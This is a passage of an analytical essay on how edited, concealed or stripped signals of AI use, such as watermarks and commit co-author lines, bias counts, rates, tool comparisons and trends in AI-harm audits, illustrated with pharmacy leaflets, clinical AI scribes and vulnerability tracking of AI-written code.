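*If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) drew on interviews with 19 people in jobs such as copywriting, law and accounting. They described removing signs of AI use as a core professional skill, both to improve the work and to protect their reputation. A single edit can therefore both improve the text and hide the use of AI, as when a copywriter deletes a stilted sentence that sounds like a chatbot.

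Students describe similar pressures. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), another study with 19 participants, students often closed tabs or dimmed their screens to hide AI use, and eight said they disclosed it only in particular settings, such as among close friends. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026) proposes that stigma, perceived risk and unclear policies make students afraid of being judged negatively, which leads them to hide their use. Disclosure also depends on the audience, as some respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would tell colleagues, but not clients, that they had used AI.

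People who do not mention using AI may still leave its traces in place. Hwang and colleagues found that 78.8% of freelancers used AI for work and that the most common practice was to disclose it only if a client asked. Nearly two thirds believed that clients could usually recognise AI work. A freelancer who thinks the client already knows has little reason to strip a watermark.

People may also have less reason to hide AI use where it is normal. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) studied professional developers, 97.8% of whom used AI to generate code, and detected no penalty for disclosing AI use in a commit message. Gai and colleagues had earlier found a penalty among code reviewers, only 41% of whom had adopted AI, but not among the adopters. Concealment is therefore probably a smaller problem for commit signatures at companies where AI use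 is normal than for watermarks on student essays.

Developers can also remove a signature without changing any code. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and that Cursor lets users and administrators switch its signature off. The unmodified output then carries no signal, and the reason may be a preference for tidy commit messages. Outsiders often cannot tell whether unsigned code came from an agent. In one case they describe, the maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request as likely AI-generated. It changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines without any agent signature, and the contributor said that AI had only supplied autocompletion. The available evidence does not settle who was right.

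Interest in removing signals is also a poor measure of concealment. Nemecek and colleagues report that after Anthropic announced Claude's watermark, a tool advertised as removing it gained more than 10,000 GitHub stars within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Many users objected to the watermark because they feared surveillance or lower-quality output, and someone who removes it for those reasons may not have broken any rule.

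### Routine adaptation

Routine adaptation isn't inherently related to harm. For example, a pharmacy branch that rewrites every leaflet in its own style does so whether or not the doses are correct. If all outputs had the same chance of being rewritten, the data would be missing completely at random. More often, the chance varies by team, language or document type. If the log records those variables, and editing is otherwise unrelated to harm, the data are missing at random and an analyst can reweight them. Reweighting alone still can't account for leaflets that another tool always translates, because none survive unmodified (a structural zero).

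Doctors vary widely in how much they edit AI-drafted clinical notes. In the Californian pilot, they left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited and changed a median of 9.0% of the words, but the average for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) likewise found one small group of clinicians who barely edited and another who edited intensively. Most of the changes deleted, condensed or reframed the text.

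Clinicians can edit drafts heavily even when the drafts are good. The ear, nose and throat specialists in the pilot reported no quality concerns in any of the 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the notes with editing data. Family doctors did report errors in some drafts, but changed a median of only 8.3%. The pilot included only three ear, nose and throat specialists, with editing data for 21 of their notes, so the exact figures are unreliable.

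This difference could still distort a watermark search. In a short text, a green-list watermark usually survives scattered changes to a tenth of the tokens but not to a third, so a search would find far more of the family doctors' notes than the specialists', although the specialists' drafts were rated better. A log that records the specialty would help correct this. It should also record who edited each note, because doctors differ so much.

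Clinicians' explanations suggest that routine reasons for editing AI-drafted notes are at least as common as correcting errors. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. The clinicians mentioned making notes more professional or quicker to review in 26 interviews; specialty detail in 25; billing, legal or evidentiary needs in 25; and protecting the accuracy of the record in 17.

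These reasons for editing are hard to separate. For legal protection, one clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling lupus out, but the cautious wording may also be more accurate. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced parts of a draft, they added hedging more often than they removed it. If they make more of these edits to overconfident drafts, even edits made for house style can make the data missing not at random.

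### Automatic processing

Some software removes signals whether or not the output is harmful. If a website converts a random share of its images to a format that drops signed metadata, their credentials are missing completely at random. If it converts only large images, and the log records file size, the data are missing at random. If it converts every image, a search by credential can't find any of them, so the website is a structural zero in that search.

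Software settings can also change which outputs carry a signal. Horikawa and colleagues report that three consecutive releases of the code editor Visual Studio Code changed the default for naming Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, as a co-author. An analyst could account for this if the log recorded the editor's version and settings.

Tools that merge code can have a similar effect. In a squash merge, the software combines several commits into one and may write the new message from a template. Horikawa and colleagues trained a detector to recognise agents' commits with the signatures masked. Its AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, when fewer Copilot commits carried a squash-merge template.

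Automatic processing is a form of repair when the software's edits depend on the content. For example, a security tool might rewrite only the functions it flags as vulnerable. Insecure code would then lose its signal more often than secure code, and the data would be missing not at random unless the log also recorded the tool's findings.

### Read, unread and nothing to hide

An output may be unmodified because someone read it and judged it good, because nobody read it, or because its user had nothing to hide. These groups of outputs can overlap, but they probably have different harm rates.

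Suppose the pharmacy chain produces 1,000 AI drafts and 6% of them contain a wrong dose. Pharmacists read half of the drafts, notice two thirds of the wrong doses and rewrite only those leaflets. Of the 500 drafts they read, 480 remain unmodified, and 10 of these (2.1%) have a wrong dose. All 500 unread drafts remain unmodified, and 30 of these (6%) have a wrong dose. A watermark detector that finds every unmodified leaflet does not show which ones a pharmacist read.

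Now suppose the chain also forbids AI for children's leaflets, and staff who break the rule always remove the watermark. The surviving records then cover only leaflets for adults. Errors might be more common in the children's leaflets because doses depend on body weight, but nobody could detect this from the surviving records, however many there were.

Unread outputs may be common in software. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. AI tools alone reviewed 58.8% of the rest, so a human took part in reviewing only about 16% of all the requests. But the developer who ran the agent may have read the code before submitting it, and that reading would leave no review on GitHub.

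Human-written code often goes without human review too. In repositories with both agent-written and human-written requests in the dataset, humans took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the human-written ones. However, people's comments on the agents' requests were often instructions to an AI tool rather than assessments of the code.

An output that someone judged good may still be harmful. In the experiment with patient messages, the doctors were asked to review the drafts, and 90% said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance. Some of the messages they sent unedited missed a medical emergency.

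### Errors from the AI and errors from the editor

An edited output can contain an error the AI made, an error the editor introduced, or both. With a logged draft, an auditor can separate the AI's errors from those that the editor or another tool added, and can see which errors someone corrected.

Some errors can be found only by checking the output against the material the AI worked from. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial AI scribes, describes notes that recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly retracted it. Comparing the draft with the final note would not reveal that mistake, because both can read plausibly, so the auditor needs the recording of the consultation.

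In the same audit, the share of sampled notes with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on what counted as an error. An auditor who judged surviving records by a strict standard and edited ones by a lenient standard could therefore find a difference that editing did not cause.

Editors often add information that the AI never had. Using a collection of 30,000 patient encounters documented with an AI scribe, *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the AI's input does not support. These additions may well be right, since a doctor may know of a recent test result or have had a conversation that the scribe did not record. But if one is wrong, the auditor should not count it as the AI's error.

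In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors mostly kept the AI's words and added their own. Across 248 notes, they added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero, removing about 5% of the AI's 44,589 words in total. Most of the AI's mistakes could have stayed in these notes, alongside any new ones from the doctors. Editors who mainly shorten drafts may instead remove correct information, such as a warning in a long leaflet that a pharmacist trims.

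## What the surviving records do to counts, rates, comparisons and trends

Repair and concealment can destroy the same number of watermarks but bias the measured error rate in opposite directions. A short formula gives the size of this bias and shows how a dataset's incident rate can be too high even when its incident count is too low.

### The bias formula

There are two ways to write the probability that an output is harmful and also keeps its signal:

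P(survives) × P(harm | survives) = P(harm) × P(survives | harm)

Dividing both sides by P(survives) gives

P(harm | survives) = P(harm) × P(survives | harm) / P(survives)

Apart from sampling noise, the rate of harm among surviving records equals the true rate, P(harm), only if harmful outputs keep their signals as often as outputs in general do. If harmful outputs keep them twice as often, the rate among surviving records is double the true rate.

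The expected number of harmful outputs among the surviving records is the true number of harmful outputs times P(survives | harm). Since a probability cannot exceed 1, signal loss can lower the expected count but cannot raise it. The rate of harm among the surviving records is the true rate times P(survives | harm) / P(survives). This ratio can be above or below 1, so signal loss can raise or lower the rate.

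The formula becomes simpler in the limiting case, where every unmodified output keeps its signal and every edited one loses it. Let u be the share of outputs that are unmodified, h₀ their harm rate and h₁ the harm rate of edited outputs. The true rate is uh₀ + (1 − u)h₁, but the surviving records give h₀. The difference is

h₀ − [uh₀ + (1 − u)h₁] = (1 − u)(h₀ − h₁)

The error therefore grows with the share of outputs that people edit and with the gap between the two harm rates, and it is zero if either the share or the gap is zero.

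### One chain, three reasons for editing

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses 10,000 AI-drafted leaflets, and staff edited 6,000 of them. A leaflet counts as harmful if the version patients receive has a wrong dose. An auditor searches for watermarks, which survive only on the 4,000 unmodified leaflets. The table shows what the auditor finds under three assumptions about why staff edited the others.

| Reason for editing | Wrong doses in unmodified leaflets | Wrong doses in edited leaflets | Incidents seen | True incidents | Rate shown | True rate |
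|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 3% | 1% | 120 | 180 | 3% | 1.8% |
| Concealment | 1% | 3% | 40 | 220 | 1% | 2.2% |
| Unrelated to harm | 2% | 2% | 80 | 200 | 2% | 2% |

With repair, the auditor misses a third of the incidents but reports a rate 1.2 percentage points too high. Two thirds of the harmful leaflets keep their watermark, compared with 40% of all leaflets, so the reported rate is the true 1.8% multiplied by 0.667/0.4, or 3%. With concealment, where staff hide their AI use mainly on the riskier leaflets, the auditor sees 40 of 220 incidents and reports less than half the true rate. If editing is unrelated to harm, the rate is correct, although the count is still far too low.

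A larger sample would not remove the bias. The usual 95% confidence interval for 120 errors in 4,000 leaflets runs from about 2.5% to 3.5%, which already excludes the true rate of 1.8%. A hundred times as many leaflets would narrow the interval to 2.95–3.05%, making the auditor more confident in the wrong rate.

The same 3% can understate the error rate of the AI's original drafts. Suppose the 6,000 drafts that pharmacists repaired originally contained 300 wrong doses, of which they fixed 240. The AI would then have made 420 wrong doses in 10,000 drafts, or 4.2%.

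Most signals fall short of the limiting case. If a quarter of the edited leaflets in the repair scenario kept their watermark, whether or not the dose was wrong, the auditor would find 135 errors in 5,500 marked leaflets, or about 2.5%, which is closer to the true rate. If, instead, half of the unmodified leaflets were too short for a detectable watermark but as accurate as the rest, the auditor would find 60 errors in 2,000 marked leaflets, which halves the count but leaves the rate at 3%.

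Epidemiologists face the same problem when a new disease appears. Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues (2015), in *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks*, explain that people with severe symptoms are more likely to seek care and so to enter a surveillance database. The share of recorded cases who die is therefore higher than the share of all cases who die. Every correction they review needs additional data on how recorded cases compare with unrecorded ones.

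### Dividing by the wrong total

An auditor who divides the incidents found by the 10,000 leaflets in the generation log will underestimate the incident rate, because the log includes edited leaflets but the incident count leaves them out. The estimates are 1.2% in the repair scenario, 0.4% with concealment and 0.8% with unrelated editing, all well below the true rates. They also rank the scenarios backwards, since repair has the lowest true rate and concealment the highest.

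This fraction estimates P(harm) × P(survives | harm), the share of all outputs that are both harmful and detectable. It is a sensible lower bound on the true rate if the incident count is sound, but a misleading estimate of the rate itself.

The mismatch can be much larger when the denominator includes human work. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* traces published software vulnerabilities back to the commits that introduced them and looks for an AI tool's signature there. In late March 2026, its dashboard listed 78 AI-linked vulnerabilities and 46,831 scanned advisories (public notices of vulnerabilities), a ratio of 0.17%. But the project traces each vulnerability back from its fix, and only 24% of the advisories came with one. Counting only those advisories raises the figure to about 0.7%.

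Even 0.7% may understate the share of vulnerabilities that AI introduced, because some of the unsigned commits may also contain AI code. The project's founder, Hanqing Zhao, made this point about an earlier total of 74 in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. A correct share still would not show how often AI code is vulnerable, because its denominator is advisories. That rate needs a denominator of AI-written commits, traced in the same way.

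A rate can also be wrong because its numerator and denominator cover different periods. In an outbreak, deaths are recorded later than cases, so dividing deaths to date by cases to date understates the risk of dying. Lipsitch and colleagues give an example in which the delay is three weeks and cases double every two weeks, which makes the estimate too low by a factor of 2^(3/2), or about 2.8. Similarly, if the number of signed AI commits doubled every six months and each vulnerability took six months to be found, dividing known vulnerabilities by all signed commits to date would give half the true rate, even if no signal were lost.

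### Comparing one tool with another

Suppose the chain uses two equally accurate drafting tools. Each produces 10,000 leaflets, staff repair both sets in the same way, and 180 wrong doses in each set still reach patients. The first tool's signal survives every edit, but the second's survives only on unmodified leaflets. The auditor therefore finds 180 wrong doses in 10,000 leaflets from the first tool and 120 in 4,000 from the second. The first tool looks 50% more dangerous by count, while the second looks worse by rate, at 3% against 1.8%.

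With concealment, the auditor would find 220 errors and an error rate of 2.2% for the tool with the durable signal, against 40 errors and 1% for the other. A company that made its signal harder to remove would then look worse on both published figures, even if the quality of its outputs hadn't changed.

A comparison of rates can be fair even when one signal is much more durable than the other. Write s₁ for the survival probability of harmful outputs and s₀ for that of harmless ones. The odds of harm among surviving records are

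observed odds = true odds × s₁/s₀

The rates of two tools are comparable if the ratio s₁/s₀ is the same for both. Suppose each tool has 200 harmful outputs in 10,000, and one keeps 90% of its signals while the other keeps 30%, regardless of harm. The auditor sees 180 incidents in 9,000 surviving records from the first tool and 60 in 3,000 from the second, so both rates are 2%. The comparison becomes misleading if editing is more closely related to harm for one tool than for the other, for example because only one tool's users check its drafts.

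Rankings of coding tools depend heavily on the signatures that tools leave. Claude Code appeared more often than any other tool among the 74 vulnerabilities, and Zhao attributed this mostly to the signature it leaves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Zhao added that code from Copilot's inline suggestions leaves no trace. Claude Code's wide use could also have contributed, and we cannot separate the two explanations from the count alone.

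In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched an archive of more than 180 million code repositories for traces of coding agents and measured how much the results depended on the signal used. In the October 2025 snapshot, looking up Claude Code's bot account found 28,154 commits. Adding a search for its signature in commit messages raised the total to 850,157, so the bot account alone had found only 3.3% of them. Claude Code ranked fifth among agents when only bot accounts were searched and second when the two methods were combined.

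Khosravani and Mockus also compared their commit counts with a separate dataset of pull requests. OpenAI's Codex had by far the most pull requests, 814,522, but only 843 detectable commits. Claude Code had only 5,137 pull requests. The likely reason is that Codex's changes usually arrive in squash merges, which erase the agent's attribution from the commit record, while Claude Code often commits directly. Either count alone would make it seem that developers hardly used one of the two agents.

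The type of record can change what a tool appears to do. Devin, another coding agent, leaves traces in both pull requests and commits. New features made up 45% of its classified pull requests but 21% of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. The two samples came from different sets of repositories, which might explain part of the gap. Still, an analyst who compared one agent's pull requests with another's commits could easily mistake a difference between records for a difference between agents.

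Car safety regulators have a similar problem. In the United States, makers of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance must report certain crashes to the road safety regulator, NHTSA. Some vehicles transmit crash data to the manufacturer automatically. For others, NHTSA notes, the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. The figures also aren't adjusted for how many vehicles each company has on the road or how far they drive. NHTSA therefore warns against using the figures to compare manufacturers' safety.

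### Edited AI outputs in the human baseline

Many studies compare AI outputs with human ones and treat everything without a signal as human. The edited AI outputs then end up in the comparison group. Let c be the share of this unmarked group that is really AI output, and let hₕ be the harm rate of the work that people did without AI. If the AI outputs in the group have harm rate h₁, the apparent human rate is

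(1 − c)hₕ + ch₁

Suppose the chain also has 4,000 leaflets that pharmacists wrote without AI, 2% of which have a wrong dose. The auditor counts the 6,000 edited AI leaflets as human-written too, so c is 0.6. In the repair scenario, the apparent human error rate is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 1%, or 1.4%. The auditor reports that AI leaflets have more than twice the error rate of human ones, 3% against 1.4%. The true rate across all the AI leaflets is 1.8%, slightly lower than the 2% for human ones.

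Concealment causes the opposite error. It raises the apparent human rate from a true 2% to 2.6% and lowers the apparent AI rate from a true 2.2% to 1%, so AI looks much safer than it is.

These reversals happen because edited and unmodified AI outputs have different harm rates. If they share a single rate hₐ, contamination only shrinks the gap between AI and human work:

hₐ − [(1 − c)hₕ + chₐ] = (1 − c)(hₐ − hₕ)

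Suppose the error rate is 2% for AI work and 1% for human work, and the share of AI outputs in the supposedly human baseline, c, is 0.6. The auditor would then see a gap of 0.4 percentage points instead of 1. A study that finds no difference between AI and human work might therefore have a badly contaminated baseline.

In practice, the size of c is hard to establish. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined 6,618 pull requests that a widely used dataset labels as human and found that at least 5% disclosed the help of a coding agent. If no others had such help, the gap would shrink by only a twentieth. But a check like this can count only the requests that still carry a disclosure, so it misses any agent-assisted requests that never had one or lost it.

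Contamination can also differ between the groups under study. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reports a considerably higher share of agent-written code in newer projects than in older ones, and argues that undetected agent activity is also much more common in the newer projects. If so, the true difference is larger than the measured one, and the newer projects would have the less reliable human baseline in a comparison of harm rates.

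### Trends

If the number of harmful outputs changes from n₁ to n₂ and their survival probability from s₁ to s₂ (where the subscripts now stand for the first and second year), the count changes by a factor of

(n₂/n₁) × (s₂/s₁)

Suppose 100 leaflets with wrong doses reach patients each year. In the first year, 10% of them keep a detectable signal. In the second, after the provider improves its watermark, 30% do. The auditor's count triples from 10 to 30, although the number of wrong leaflets reaching patients hasn't changed. If that number had halved in the second year, the count would still have risen, from 10 to 15. A drop in signal survival can likewise hide real growth. If the true number triples while survival falls from 30% to 10%, the count stays the same.

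Epidemiologists call this surveillance bias, which Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero (2023), in *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer*, define as a difference in frequency that comes from a change in detection rather than in risk. For example, in *Surveillance intensity influences the observed incidence of delayed hyponatremia*, the recorded frequency of low blood sodium in the days after pituitary surgery rose from 11.7% of patients in 2004–2010 to 27.4% in 2018–2025, a factor of 2.3. Over the same period, the share of patients whose sodium the hospital measured five to seven days after surgery rose from 22% to 55%, a factor of 2.5. More testing could account for all of that increase, but it does not explain why the recorded frequency dipped to 9.6% in the years in between, when testing rose to 39%.

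The share of signals that survive can change much faster than it did in the hospital. In February 2026, 26.3% of the Copilot commit messages that Horikawa and colleagues collected contained the line "Initial plan". By April only 8.8% did, although the share later recovered. A count of Copilot's commits based on that line would have fallen by two thirds in two months even if Copilot had made just as many commits.

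An analyst can also create a false trend by improving the search between snapshots. Khosravani and Mockus first searched for commits by Replit, an online coding service, with a pattern that matched only 4 in the October 2025 snapshot. A corrected pattern matched 312,705 in that snapshot and 314,779 in the April 2026 one. If they had used the corrected pattern only on the later snapshot, they would have reported growth from 4 commits to 314,779, when the count had barely changed. They avoided this by running the corrected pattern on both.

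A lost signal is only one reason an incident might be missing from a public incident database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters. Someone has to detect the harm and recognise it as an AI failure, a record of it has to survive, the record has to reach a person who reports it, and the report has to be picked up by the database and judged to be within scope. The biases at these stages multiply. If one type of harm has an 80% chance of passing each of six filters and another has a 60% chance, about 26% of the first type reach the database but only about 5% of the second.

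A change at any filter can look like a change in harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to build an index of AI incidents for insurers, identifies two opposing changes in a database that relies on press coverage. Public interest in AI brings in more reports as use grows, but individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that a single prolific volunteer often submits many of the reports on an incident. One such volunteer described stopping when further articles added nothing new or when time ran out.

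### When a count is a lower bound

If every surviving record is a real incident and none is counted twice, the count is a lower bound on the true number, because lost signals can only remove incidents. An auditor who finds 120 wrong doses in marked leaflets can say there were at least 120, regardless of why other leaflets were edited.

False positives invalidate the lower bound, and they matter more when the auditor searches a lot of human work. Suppose the auditor in the repair scenario also scans 400,000 old leaflets that people wrote, 2% of which have a wrong dose. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of these as AI-written, it adds 4,000 leaflets and 80 wrong doses to the dataset. This raises the total to 200 incidents, more than the 180 that the AI leaflets contained.

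Signatures in code are often less reliable than they look. Khosravani and Mockus describe their 850,157 Claude Code commits as a lower bound, but when they checked message-signature matches from that snapshot by hand, they confirmed only 59 of 76, even after excluding the faulty Replit pattern. The sample covered several agents, so it does not give an error rate for Claude Code alone, but it is a reason to treat the total as an estimate rather than a lower bound. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also describes its detection methods as giving lower bounds on AI use. It checked pull requests linked to an AI tool only by branch name, and confirmed AI involvement for 98% of those with the prefix "copilot/" and 95% with "codex/", but only 49% with "cursor/" and 42% with "claude/". The unconfirmed matches are not all false, but a lower bound can include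 only confirmed cases.

Double counting is easier to fix if the records identify the underlying event. The bot-account and message searches for Claude Code found the same 21,971 commits, and Khosravani and Mockus counted each once. They also removed copies of repositories. NHTSA warns that the car crash data may include several reports of one crash. Duplicate complaints about online content can be harder to identify. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses the total number of notices that platforms receive, although several users may have reported the same incident.

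Even when the count from surviving records is a valid lower bound, the rate may not be. Lost signals reduce both the number of incidents and the number of records the auditor divides by. In the repair scenario they reduce the number of records by a larger proportion, so the count of 120 is too low and the rate of 3% is too high.

Two lower bounds do not establish a ranking. If one tool has at least 180 incidents and another at least 120, the second may still have more. To show that the first has more, an auditor would need an upper limit below 180 for the second. Lower bounds do not establish growth either, since "at least 10" last year and "at least 30" this year are both true if there were 100 incidents in each year. To show growth, the auditor would need an upper limit below 30 for last year, or evidence that the survival probability had stayed the same.

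Aviation regulators have long collected reports that omit an unknown share of incidents. Pilots, controllers and mechanics in the United States can voluntarily report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Whether they report depends on their motivation, how serious the incident seemed and whether they know the system exists. The FAA advises that the reports should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends, but says they can be very effective for identifying hazards. A pharmacy auditor could use surviving records the same way. Even one marked leaflet that confuses a child's dose with an adult's is enough reason to check how the tool handles children's doses.

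## AI-written code: vulnerability counts and agent-versus-human comparisons

Most public figures on AI-written code depend on developers leaving a tool's signature in their commits. Removing the signature does not change the code, so a new default setting can lower the count of vulnerabilities attributed to AI or cause a dataset to label an agent's work as human.

### Commit signatures and who controls them

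A commit is a saved set of changes to a project, with an author, a message and a date. Coding agents identify themselves in commits in two main ways. Devin and GitHub's Copilot agent commit from their own accounts. Claude Code commits from the developer's account and, by default, ends the commit message with a line that names Claude as co-author. Unlike an image's Content Credential, this line has no cryptographic protection, and anyone can type or delete it.

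Developers can reword Claude Code's attribution line. If an administrator switches off Cursor's signature for a whole company, a search by signature will find none of that company's Cursor commits, however many there are. Defaults probably matter even more, because many people never change them. Visual Studio Code changed its default for naming Copilot in three consecutive releases, so one of two otherwise identical commits could name Copilot and the other not, because their authors had installed different releases.

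Studies comparing coding agents with people often start from AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents, mostly Codex, and 6,618 labelled as human. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) lists the signals used to label a pull request as an agent's: its branch name, the account that opened it, or Claude's co-author line.

AIDev identifies Claude Code pull requests only by their co-author line. Ghaleb found this line in all 458 Claude Code pull requests in one part of the dataset. But a pull request without the line could not have been labeled as Claude Code, so this finding doesn't show that developers rarely delete it.

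A surviving signature does not prove that the agent wrote all the code. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged agent pull requests from AIDev. The agent made all the substantive changes in 67.1% of them, a person made them all in 6.2%, and both contributed in 21.8%. The rest were unclear.

### How git blame reassigns a line

The *git blame* command in Git, the software that stores most projects' history, shows the last commit that changed each line of a file. That may not be the commit that introduced a flaw.

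Suppose Claude Code writes a line that pastes a visitor's text straight into a database query, which lets an attacker run their own commands. The commit carries Claude's signature. A month later, a developer renames a variable on that line. Git blame now attributes the line to the developer's commit, which has no AI signature, although the agent's flaw is still there. If an agent instead tidies up a vulnerable line that a person wrote, git blame can attribute the person's flaw to the agent.

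A single commit can change the author that git blame shows for many lines. In the open-source project lingo.dev, one code-style update was the first commit to modify 128 lines written by Devin. For 111 of them, it changed only details such as formatting, names or values, not the structure of the code. Git blame would no longer trace any of those lines directly to Devin.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, measured how often this kind of editing happens by following the lines of merged AIDev pull requests for at least five months. In that time, someone changed or deleted 20.1% of the lines from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, and 21.5% of those from Devin. Deleted lines no longer matter to a vulnerability search, but about 13% of the lines in each group were changed and kept, and git blame would trace these to a new commit. Around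 a fifth of these changes affected only whitespace.

People made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' code, so git blame would usually reassign a modified line from an agent to a person. That percentage depends on signatures, because some of those people may have used an agent that left none. The human share falls to 83.7% if commits whose co-author line names an agent also count as agent commits.

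Git blame makes other mistakes. Earlier research that Rahman and colleagues cite found that blaming whole lines identified the right commit in 75% to 91% of cases, while tracking individual words and symbols did so in 94.5% to 99.2%.

### Vibe Security Radar, step by step

Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar combines git blame with a signature search. Its name refers to "vibe coding", in which people let an AI write software and do not read the result. Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* describes the procedure, which comes down to five steps:

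1. **Advisory.** The project collects public notices of vulnerabilities from several databases.
2. **Fix commit.** It looks for the commit that repaired the flaw, first through links in the databases and then by searching GitHub.
3. **Introducing commit.** It compares the code before and after the fix and runs git blame to find the commits that the faulty lines came from. To reduce noise, it does this only in files that a language model considers relevant to security.
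4. **Signature check.** It searches those commits for co-author lines, bot email addresses and other traces of 40 AI coding tools.
5. **Causal verification.** A language model works out from the fix what the flaw was, then judges whether the AI-signed commit introduced it. The project drops the case if none of the signed commits seems responsible.

The last step removes many false matches, such as an agent's commit that only tidied up a vulnerable line. It cannot recover missed cases, because the model is given only commits that already carry an AI signature. In the database example, git blame identifies the commit by the developer who renamed the variable. That commit has no AI signature, so it is never passed to the model.

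Georgia Tech SSLab warns that the model it uses for verification, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, may misjudge borderline cases. Recent entries on the project's dashboard list a different model, GPT-5.4 High. If the project switched models, part of any change in the count could come from one model being stricter than the other.

Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports 74 confirmed cases from over 43,000 advisories, including 14 critical and 25 high-severity vulnerabilities. About 18 cases date from 2025, 6 from January 2026, 15 from February and 35 from March. The March figure covers only part of the month, since a later version of the dashboard, with coverage to 24 March, lists 78 cases in total.

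The March count is nearly six times the January count. Growing use of coding agents is a likely cause. Zhao, the project's founder, told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code alone had accounted for over 4% of public commits on GitHub in the previous month. But each vulnerability is counted in the month it became public, not the month an agent wrote the code, so a burst of disclosures from one project can also raise the count.

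OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, may have had such a burst. It accounts for around 20 of the 74 cases and five of the ten most recent entries on the March dashboard. Without OpenClaw, the rise would be smaller but would remain, even if all 20 of its cases became public in February and March. The other projects would still have had 30 cases in those two months, or 15 a month, compared with at most 6 in January.

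Claude Code's lead in the count is weaker evidence, because it partly reflects the tool's consistent signature. In the 1,226 projects that Horikawa and colleagues studied, Claude Code made 141,034 of the 169,761 commits with a recognised agent signature, or 83%. If every agent introduced vulnerabilities at the same rate per commit, about 83% of the cases found by a signature search of those projects would still be Claude Code's. The researchers left out Codex because their rules could not identify its commits.

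The dashboard's count includes only eight tools, though the project lists 40 as monitored. Some of the missing tools may have few users or a good safety record. But the search will always return zero for a tool whose commits carry no signature.

### Is the true number five to ten times higher?

Zhao estimates that the true number of AI-linked vulnerabilities is five to ten times the number detected, or roughly 400 to 700 across open-source software. Zhao gave Infosecurity Magazine the example of OpenClaw, which has over 300 security advisories and relies heavily on vibe coding. Its developers have removed most traces of AI tools, so the team can confirm only around 20 cases.

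The multiplier of five to ten fits OpenClaw if AI introduced 100 to 200 of its 300 vulnerabilities, compared with the 20 confirmed cases. A share between a third and two thirds is plausible for a project that relies heavily on AI, but the real share is unknown.

The multiplier is harder to extend to other projects. If AI introduced all 300 of OpenClaw's vulnerabilities, adding the 54 confirmed cases from elsewhere would give 354, or 4.8 times the original 74. Even under this extreme assumption, the total falls just short of the bottom of Zhao's range unless other projects have hidden cases too. For the total to reach 740, ten times the original count, the other projects would need 440 cases, about eight times the confirmed 54.

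OpenClaw may not be typical of those projects. Its developers removed most of the traces, while a project that keeps Claude Code's default may retain nearly all of them. A project that mainly uses Copilot's inline suggestions could have many AI-written flaws and no signatures. The right multiplier therefore depends on which tools each project uses and how it handles their signatures, so we can't estimate an average from one project.

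Another reason to expect more cases is that the search can trace only the 24% of advisories that come with a fix. If AI-linked vulnerabilities were equally common among the rest, there would be about 325 cases instead of 78, before allowing for any stripped signatures. But the untraced advisories include those for closed-source products, where AI use may differ and which Zhao's estimate does not cover.

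A total several times higher than 78 is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured the multiplier. Applying one multiplier to every month would also be risky, because the share of commits with a signature can change.

### Why content detectors do not replace lost signatures

Software might still recognise an agent's commits from their content after developers remove the signatures. Horikawa and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 7,837,946 commits. They used signatures to label the agents' commits, then removed the signatures and other mentions of the tools. The detectors had to distinguish agents' commits from people's in projects outside their training data.

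One of the best detectors, which analyses the words in the message and the code, reached an AUC of 0.859. But agents had made only 5.9% of the commits in the test, and 33.2% of the commits the detector flagged came from agents. It detected 49.7% of the agent commits.

In 100,000 commits, 5,900 of them by agents, this detector would flag about 8,800. Around 2,900 of the flagged commits would be by agents and 5,900 by people. The detector would miss the other 3,000 agent commits. If agents wrote half of the commits, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 89%. A test with equal numbers of agent and human commits can therefore make a detector look much more precise than it would be in an audit.

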